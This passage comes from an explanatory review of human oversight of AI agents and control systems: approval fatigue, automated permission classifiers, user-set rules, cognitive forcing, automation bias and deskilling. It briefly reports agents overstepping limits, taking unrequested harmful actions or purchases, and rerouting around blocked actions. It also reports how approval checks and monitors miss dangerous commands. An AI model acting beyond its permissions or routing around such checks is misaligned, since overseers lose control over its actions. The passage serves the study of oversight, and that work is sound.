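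Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. It is more informative that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code put to them. A plan arrives before the work begins, covers the whole task, and concerns something the user has an opinion about, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one command. But plans may also need correcting more often than commands do, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

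Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure detection. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

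Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers protecting their work might well catch more than 13.6 per cent. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). People caught only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so having a person approve everything as well would have added very little protection in this test, at least with prompts of this kind.

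People tend to describe their own habits favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

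In the survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of requests they didn't expect. If they behave as they say, a designer can get more scrutiny by asking for approval only for those actions.

Many experienced users arrange to get fewer prompts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users gave it more freedom as they gained experience. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. The 97 per cent approval rate excludes the actions these users were no longer asked to approve.

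Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users to approve every action covered by a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance. They found no way to set browser permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

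### Sorting requests by risk

Dividing actions into risk tiers can reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic's Claude Code uses three tiers. It can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project, because users can review those edits later. All other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

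The classifier first runs a fast filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reasons about what the filter flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence what it approves.

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
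| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17 per cent miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous cases, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

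Here too, false alarms outnumber real ones when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about 91 safe actions for every dangerous one it caught, and the two stages together would block about five. To spare the user these false alarms, Anthropic returns a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That works for code, where trying again is easy, but a grid controller may not have time for a second attempt.

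Among sessions flagged by its safety monitoring, Anthropic also found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so part of this difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

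### Letting users set the rules

Another way to cut requests is to let people decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

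| | Approve every action | A model picks what to ask | User sets four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Participants could set each one to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve each action individually. Yan's experiment doesn't establish why, but people who have set rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk.

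In the middle column, the model passed 10 actions on to people, and 7 of them were unrequested, so 70 per cent of its "alarms" were real. People still approved 46 per cent of those seven. The requests described each action neutrally, without saying that the model had flagged it as suspicious, and a low false-alarm rate is of limited use if people can't tell that a request is an alarm.

The day was simulated, with no real money or accounts at stake. Yan decided which actions counted as overreach. Most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group only, so the comparison was not fully randomised. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group asked to approve every action remained statistically significant.

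### Batching and showing the exact action

A person can judge an approval request only if it shows what the action will do, and many requests show only a command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In their example, an agent asks to run "cargo build", an ordinary command for compiling a program. If an attacker has tampered with a component of the project, the command can also read the user's login key and change their settings, and the request doesn't show this. They also argue that frequent prompts lead people to approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off.

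YoloFS is a file system that holds back an AI agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. During the work, it prompts the user only about sensitive access, and it shows the agent what each command did. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. In 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, and the user was interrupted less.

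These tests do not show whether a person would spot one bad change among 40 good ones in the final review. Batching also works only for actions that software can hold back. YoloFS can delay a change to a file, but it can't take back a login key that the agent has already sent, and a grid operator can't hold a day's switching for approval in the evening.

For the overloaded line, "Allow switching plan 7?" would be a poor request. The operator could check every part of a better one, such as "Open breaker N3 and close N5 at substation North. Line 12 falls to 97%, line 14 rises to 93%. Takes effect at 16:05." But precise wording is not enough, since Yan's participants saw plain descriptions with the amounts and recipients and still approved many unrequested actions. No study described here measures separately how much precise wording helps.

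The response options also matter. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing a single action and refusing a whole approach. If the operator refuses to open breaker N3 because a crew is working nearby, the controller should not then propose opening a different breaker that puts the same crew at risk. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the operator may just have been tired.

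Some agents require the user to pay attention rather than answer a request. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, describe "watch mode", in which the user must directly supervise the agent while it works on sensitive sites such as a bank's. They point out that a user can watch the screen without paying attention, and that triggering the mode too often interrupts the work.

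### The draft Human Escalation Mechanism

Software also needs a rule for what an agent does while it waits for an answer. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes letting a supervising program outside the agent put the agent's session into a pending state. The agent cannot opt out of this state, and it cannot change anything until a person decides.

The draft defines ten kinds of trigger, including a policy that requires human approval, the agent's statement that it is unsure, a measured value crossing a threshold, and an exhausted budget. If a grid company used it, line 12 reaching 95 per cent could be one such trigger. The supervising program would then send a request to the first person on a list and move to the next if that person didn't answer. Whoever answered could approve the action, approve it with limits, redirect the agent, end the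 session or defer the decision. Some triggers rule out certain answers. For instance, if the organisation has cancelled the overall task, nobody can approve further work on it except to clean up.

The mechanism would address one fault Khan found in existing frameworks, where other actions went ahead while one was waiting for approval. It does little about approval fatigue, because Sato leaves whoever deploys the system to decide how requests are delivered. An organisation could follow the draft exactly and still send its operators 58 requests a day. A complete pause would not always be safe on a grid, where waiting can do harm. The draft lets the organisation configure what happens when time runs out, and some of its triggers notify a person without stopping the agent. A grid company would have to make those choices in advance for each type of action.

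Sato presents the mechanism as a technical specification for the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The mechanism could let overseers intervene and stop the system, but under Article 14 they should also understand the system and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A pause can't ensure either.

HEM is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The version of 10 June 2026 had no IETF stream, meaning no part of the organisation had adopted it, and it expires on 10 December 2026.

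## When less effort weakens the check

Operators need to make some effort to catch faults, since accepting everything takes the least effort and catches none. Interface designers usually try to reduce operators' effort, and most of the tools described so far are meant to do this. Designers therefore need to know which effort to keep.

### The danger of overload

People can hold only about four items in working memory when they cannot rehearse them. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite this finding in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* and argue that thinking beyond the limit breaks down rather than just slowing. Stress makes this worse by narrowing attention to whatever seems most urgent, so a grid operator dealing with an overload on line 12 may miss the alarm for line 20. According to a 2023 industry report they cite, computer security teams received an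 average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them.

Overload can therefore cause operators to miss faults and act late, but it is less clear whether it makes them accept bad advice. Some theories predict that automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, grows under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on both cognitive load and time pressure as inconclusive. Reducing operators' load may therefore help them notice more alarms without stopping them from approving faulty recommendations.

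### The danger of effortless acceptance

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system does not flag. The report identifies the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of this bias. Experts show it too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

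Other studies have found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Online experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily a grid operator would accept a bad action, though the radiologists show that expertise alone is not enough protection.

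Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that below some level of understanding, a person can still click "approve" but can no longer verify an output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it or recognise when to stop. In their view, oversight then fails abruptly because using the AI hides the person's weakness until something unusual happens. Theirs is a position paper, and they do not measure where the threshold lies.

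Having too little to do is also a danger. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the driver had to keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake without touching them. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. From six seconds before the impact, the driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

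Boredom was only part of the problem, since a warning at 5.6 seconds might have given even a distracted driver time to brake. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that people check reliable automation least when they have several other tasks, so Uber should not have given the driver just any extra work. An operator can rubber-stamp decisions because they have too little to do or too much, and extra paperwork would help in neither case.

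### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means building a step into the interface that interrupts quick acceptance and gets the person to think about the decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is.

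They analysed data from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs:

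- *On demand*: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked for it.
- *Update*: the participant decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- *Wait*: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers the first half of the task, finding the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
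|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. It also did not improve overall accuracy, so participants must have lost about as much when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time without forcing and 67 per cent with it. This five-point gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters a great deal for a more reliable AI, because more of its advice would be right.

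Suppose an AI controller is wrong in 5 decisions out of 100 and forcing has the same effects. Operators would judge about one more of the five faulty decisions correctly (5 × 0.19), but about five fewer of the 95 sound ones (95 × 0.05). Forcing would be worthwhile only if missing a faulty decision does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

It is unclear whether the forcing designs make people less satisfied. Participants rated these designs as more complex, but on average they did not find the task harder, and the small drops in trust and liking were not significant. However, ratings and performance were correlated, with people handling the AI's mistakes best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

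Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort. The share who followed wrong suggestions fell from 77 to 57 per cent in this group and from 50 to 37 per cent among the rest, though the second fall was not statistically significant. These falls of 20 and 13 points are too similar to show that the two groups respond differently.

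### Later experiments

The most worrying result for cognitive forcing comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, over a third of them students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right on only 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it.

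Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. Those who decided first got 52 per cent of their final answers right, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so the other 48 per cent matched the AI's. Their unaided answers had not become less accurate over the experiment, so many of them must have abandoned a right answer. Only 12.5 per cent of all the physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, rising to 37.5 per cent when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system.

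The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves whenever they disagreed with it. If so, deciding first only protects people who believe their own answer. A control room could show how often the AI controller's recent predictions came true, instead of an accuracy figure from before it went into service. In the last block, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, so the wrong advice may not be the only cause of the gap between the groups.

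Letting people ask for advice has a different weakness: they often don't ask. In the first experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time, but when participants had to press a key to see its answer, they did so in only 26.5 per cent of cases. Overall accuracy was no better than when the answer was always on screen. Participants did significantly worse on pairs where the AI was right, because they often went without its help, and slightly but not significantly better on pairs where it was wrong. When they did ask, they followed the advice more than when it appeared automatically.

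*AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions another failure of forcing, an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, of explanations that deliberately left something out so that people had to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions with these partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

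Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In an online study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The plans for three of the tasks had a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

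People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. All four groups reported about the same load. However, an additional statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, shows the assumptions group with the lowest accuracy instead of the highest. It also reverses which tasks were easier, so right and wrong answers may have been swapped in the model. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question.

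Participants answered the what-if question without a simulator, so its poor result does not necessarily count against tools such as TRACE-RL. They had to imagine the consequences, and in separate interviews one person called this "more mental work than I expected". Several interviewees ended up checking whether the plan seemed logical instead of tracing what a change would lead to, a task that a restore service would do for them.

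Delay is the simplest drawback to calculate. A 30-second wait before each of 96 decisions would take up 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and an operator facing a ten-minute deadline would notice each one. Imposing the wait on only five consequential decisions would take two and a half minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. But the software would have to identify those cases, and it might miss an error that the controller makes with high confidence.

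### What the operator's answer can change

Making operators think is pointless if their answer cannot change what the controller does. Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute, to describe how much influence a person has. They start with the oracle machine, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. They treat the AI system as the program T and the person as the source. The function f turns each question into the person's answer, and Tᶠ represents the two working together.

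A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the program does not count, because stopping it produces no result. Chiodo and colleagues use this criterion to define three arrangements. The grid examples in the table are illustrations.

| Arrangement | Real queries | On the overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The operator can let the switching go ahead or stop it |
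| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final result | The operator picks either the switching or the 30 MW change |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The operator rules out substation North because of a repair crew, the controller searches again, the operator sets a cost limit, and so on |

In the theory's terms, a program under trivial monitoring is a "total function", and its result is the same whoever is watching, unless they stop it. Endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the program turns the whole problem into one question and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the program can send several questions and compute between them.

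The number of questions also affects cognitive load. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ possible plans, or about a million. In theory, the program could list all these plans and let the operator choose one, but the list would be too long to read.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because each real query reveals something about what the program is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. They acknowledge that after dozens of exchanges it becomes hard to say whose input caused a bad result. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test whether people catch more faults when they have more real queries to answer.

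State restore and action query do not fit neatly into any row of the table. The operator uses these tools to question the software, whereas in a real query the software requests input from the operator. An operator could simulate 50 alternatives in A3S and still only be able to allow or stop the controller's action, which would leave the live system in trivial monitoring. The tools improve the operator's answer, f, but the live controls determine how much effect that answer can have. A company that installs a what-if service should therefore also let operators carry out the alternatives they find.

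The definition also doesn't require anyone to think, so an operator who answers "yes" to everything still qualifies mathematically as an oracle. Chiodo and colleagues warn that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement. The experiments by Kokje and Kornowicz also showed that people often leave optional help unused. Before claiming that a query service improves oversight, a company should check how often operators use it on decisions that later turn out to be faulty.

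### Adjusting the work to the operator's capacity

Software could vary how much an operator has to check. Conklin and colleagues propose this for a submarine, where a technician who runs the combat systems would also watch a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. The software would estimate the technician's load from data that the submarine already records, so it would not need wearable sensors such as the heart monitor that AI4REALNET's module needs. More than 15 nearby vessels, or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load.

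The software would combine this estimate with the risk of each alert. It could handle an alert automatically, show the technician only the riskiest step of the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or pass the case to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate. Fewer low-value alerts would reach the technician during busy periods.

A submarine is often busiest when a cyberattack would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate exposure to attack separately, mainly from whether outside connections are active, and lower the threshold for showing alerts when exposure is high. Because hiding alerts could also teach the technician to trust the software too much, they propose that the software keep every hidden case for later audit and regularly make the technician review a sample, a form of deliberate friction.

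The paper warns in its table of signals that an attacker might be able to influence the volume of alerts, yet the software it describes uses alert volume to help estimate the technician's capacity. This detail needs fixing, because an intruder who set off hundreds of harmless alerts might cause the software to hide more of them.

The paper is a proposal and contains no data from operators. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that such records can predict when people review less well, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Their proposed thresholds still need calibration. A grid company could test the idea fairly cheaply by checking whether operators miss more planted faults when many lines are out of service.

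### Keeping the effort of judging

Given these two dangers, a possible compromise is for the interface to find and compute information and leave the judgment to the operator. For the overloaded line, the software would restore the situation at 16:00, leave out unavailable actions, run the simulations and show the results side by side. The operator would decide which alternative to test, whether to believe the wind forecast, and whether five extra points of margin are worth €3,000.

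Cognitive forcing could then protect the operator's judgement without bringing back the drudgery. For a few consequential decisions, the screen could show the simulated results of both actions and ask the operator to choose before revealing the controller's preference. This would take little extra time, because the operator has to compare the results anyway. Given the experiment with the physicians, though, operators may still abandon a correct choice once they see that the controller disagrees.

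The best support for the compromise comes from five studies, cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants in total. In these studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes a similar result from Vasconcelos and colleagues and adds that paying people for correct decisions also helped. People seem to check more when checking takes little effort or when they have an incentive to do it. The advantage of full over partial explanations is consistent with this.

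But the boundary between computing and judging is hard to draw. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that people disengage when a system takes over the analysis, even if they still make the final choice. They think deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully solve this, because the person and the AI still analyse the problem separately and the person then has to make sense of the AI's answer. They recommend adding friction to the analysis itself, for example by having the software ask about the person's reasoning. Their paper is conceptual, but the results from the simulated formaldehyde plant give some reason for concern, because participants with AI suggestions reported less load but had lower situation awareness.

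The compromise is a sensible design rule, but the evidence for it is indirect and comes mostly from short tasks outside control rooms. None of these experiments varied the two kinds of effort separately. A direct test would need four groups of operators. Two groups would run simulations by hand, and the other two would have them run automatically. In each pair, one group would have to make a choice before seeing the controller's preference. If the compromise is right, the group with automatic simulations that has to choose first should correct the most planted faults before the deadline, without rejecting many more sound decisions than the other groups.

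## How oversight work changes over months

Most experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, but operators may supervise an AI controller for years. Their motivation can fade if they never see their work make a difference. They can also lose skill at the underlying task, as Bainbridge warned. They may learn where the controller tends to fail, but that knowledge goes out of date when the developers change the controller.

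Even a conscientious operator can lose the habit of checking, too. Suppose one in 100 of the controller's decisions is faulty, and the operator simulates alternatives to five randomly chosen decisions per shift. After 20 shifts, or 100 checks, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the checked decisions was faulty. The operator may well conclude that checking is a waste of time. Rest breaks won't restore a habit lost over months, though they can restore attention that has flagged during a shift.

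### What overseers want from an interface

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran co-design workshops, in which prospective users help design a product. The participants were six computer science students and six psychology researchers, all with grading experience. In groups of three, they first had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. In a second session, each group built a paper model of the interface it would have liked.

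Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They had about 15 seconds per answer, which was far too little, and they reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. They preferred to focus on a subset, such as unusual answers or students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away, while another in the same group tried to save students from failing and enjoyed the work more. That preference could bias oversight, because someone who enjoys raising marks may neglect marks that are too high.

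The participants wanted four things from an interface:

- *A clear role.* Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, which had tempted them to grade everything again.
- *Insight into the AI.* They asked for confidence scores, explanations and the AI's general grading policy.
- *A worthwhile contribution.* One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least sure about, "where they need me most".
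- *Contact with others.* One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other graders. Some wanted to discuss decisions with the AI as if it were a colleague.

Faas and colleagues organise these requests using the SMART model of work design, a theory from organisational psychology about which job features keep people motivated and satisfied. The control-room examples in the table are illustrations.

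| Good work is | Example from the workshops | Possible equivalent in a grid control room |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating: varied and meaningful | A separate area for borderline answers | Reviewing unusual decisions as well as routine ones |
| Mastery: people understand the job and how well they do it | Statistics on the effect of a correction | A record of whether past overrides helped |
| Autonomous: people choose how and when to work | Sorting answers and saving some for later | Choosing a quiet hour for reviewing past decisions |
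| Relational: people have contact with others | Sharing odd answers | Discussing an override with the next shift |
| Tolerable: demands are manageable and don't conflict | Progress bars and reminders to stop | No reviews during an emergency |

They derive twelve points from this for designers to consider, but don't present them as rules because the points can conflict. For instance, an AI with a human-like manner may satisfy a wish for company but also make people trust it too much. The participants had done the job for only 20 minutes and had no urgent decisions to make, and nobody tested whether an interface designed this way would keep people motivated or help them catch errors.

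### Eight tutors over three months

Some of the same researchers then followed people who did oversight as part of their job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a university statistics course in which 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Eight tutors read anonymised records of these chats and wrote feedback on at least five a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The team held workshops after weeks 6 and 12 and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

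The tutors soon found the work repetitive and talked about it less and less at their meetings. The lecturer wanted to be sure of the quality of their feedback before using it, so it had no effect on the assistant for the first two months. One tutor said they "don't know whether it helps". People normally feel more competent with practice, but only one tutor's questionnaire answers showed an increase between weeks 5 and 9. The tutors also had not agreed on how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in different chats.

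In week 9 the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing chats, for example by length;
- a way to save a chat for later;
- a page for sharing chats with the other tutors;
- an inbox with comments on each tutor's feedback;
- a way to send messages to students;
- new instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback, to keep its explanations short and give less away in its hints.

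The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them pick more interesting chats. They had already been passing chats around privately, and the sharing page gave them "a sense of community". Seven of the eight rated their mastery of the task higher than before the changes, but seven also rated their contact with others the same or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page made them notice how little contact the task offered. All the changes came at once and there was no comparison group, so the ratings can't show which change helped, or whether the tutors would have felt more competent by week 12 anyway.

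Two problems remained that a better interface could not solve. The tutors could not tell from a single update of the assistant's instructions whether their later feedback made any difference. To fix that, the organisation would have to use the feedback regularly and report back on it. The tutors also lacked a common standard for a good answer. An interface can display a standard or show tutors where they disagree, but, as Faas and colleagues point out, someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do.

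Bored tutors plausibly miss more of the assistant's errors, but the researchers did not measure how many the tutors caught.

### What eight tutors can say about control rooms

A sample of eight is good for discovering common problems. If 30 per cent of overseers have a certain problem, a random group of eight has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects 10 per cent, the chance is 57 per cent. A sample of eight is much less useful for estimating how common a problem is. After twelve weeks all eight tutors called the task repetitive, but they all worked on one course with one assistant. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the share of overseers who would say the same would reach down to 63 per cent.

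The tutors' job also differed from a grid operator's. They reviewed chats afterwards, could skip most of the 2,493 interactions, and did oversight as a side task. A grid operator has deadlines and can't leave an overload until the next day. Faas and colleagues expect people who monitor in real time to suffer more from long uneventful periods than from repetition.

An operator who overrides the controller can watch the load on line 12 fall, so it should be easier for operators than it was for the tutors to tell whether an intervention worked. The problem could easily return when operators report recurring faults to the developers. An operator who has reported three times that the controller mishandles substation North, and has never had a reply, will probably stop reporting. The company could show the status of each report on screen, provided that someone deals with the reports. Operators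 also need a standard for what counts as a fault. If the company has not said when five extra points of margin are worth €3,000, two operators can reasonably disagree about whether the same decision is faulty.

### Loss of skill

The best measurements of skill loss come from AI-assisted colonoscopy. A doctor searches the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the video. Because the doctor still does the search, the AI is closer to a recommendation tool than to a controller that acts alone.

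After Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors found fewer adenomas, a common type of polyp, in colonoscopies done without it than they had before (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance was partly to blame (Fortune, 2025). A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up, and found no significant loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

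| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a success | Finding at least one adenoma | Finding at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| Success rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |
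| When the second measurement took place | While the doctors used AI in other procedures | After the doctors had stopped using AI |

Neither study is conclusive. The Polish researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a considerable loss. Its 95% interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

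Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference in timing may explain the results, with skill dropping while people have the AI and recovering once it is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to control rooms, because an operator whose AI controller fails has to take over at once, before any lost skill can recover.

In a three-year Japanese study with 53 doctors, those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in procedures without AI, while the others' performance did not change significantly, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

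*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots' manual skills held up fairly well but automation weakened the skills a grid operator needs most: keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Manual skills may also decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of airline pilots, *Flying the needles*, whose title includes the claim that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

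### A year in a cancer clinic

The fullest account of how checking changes over time comes from radiation oncology. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year in a hospital network that had introduced an AI system for planning radiation treatment. They worked with 42 doctors, physicists, planners and administrators, holding 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they did their jobs.

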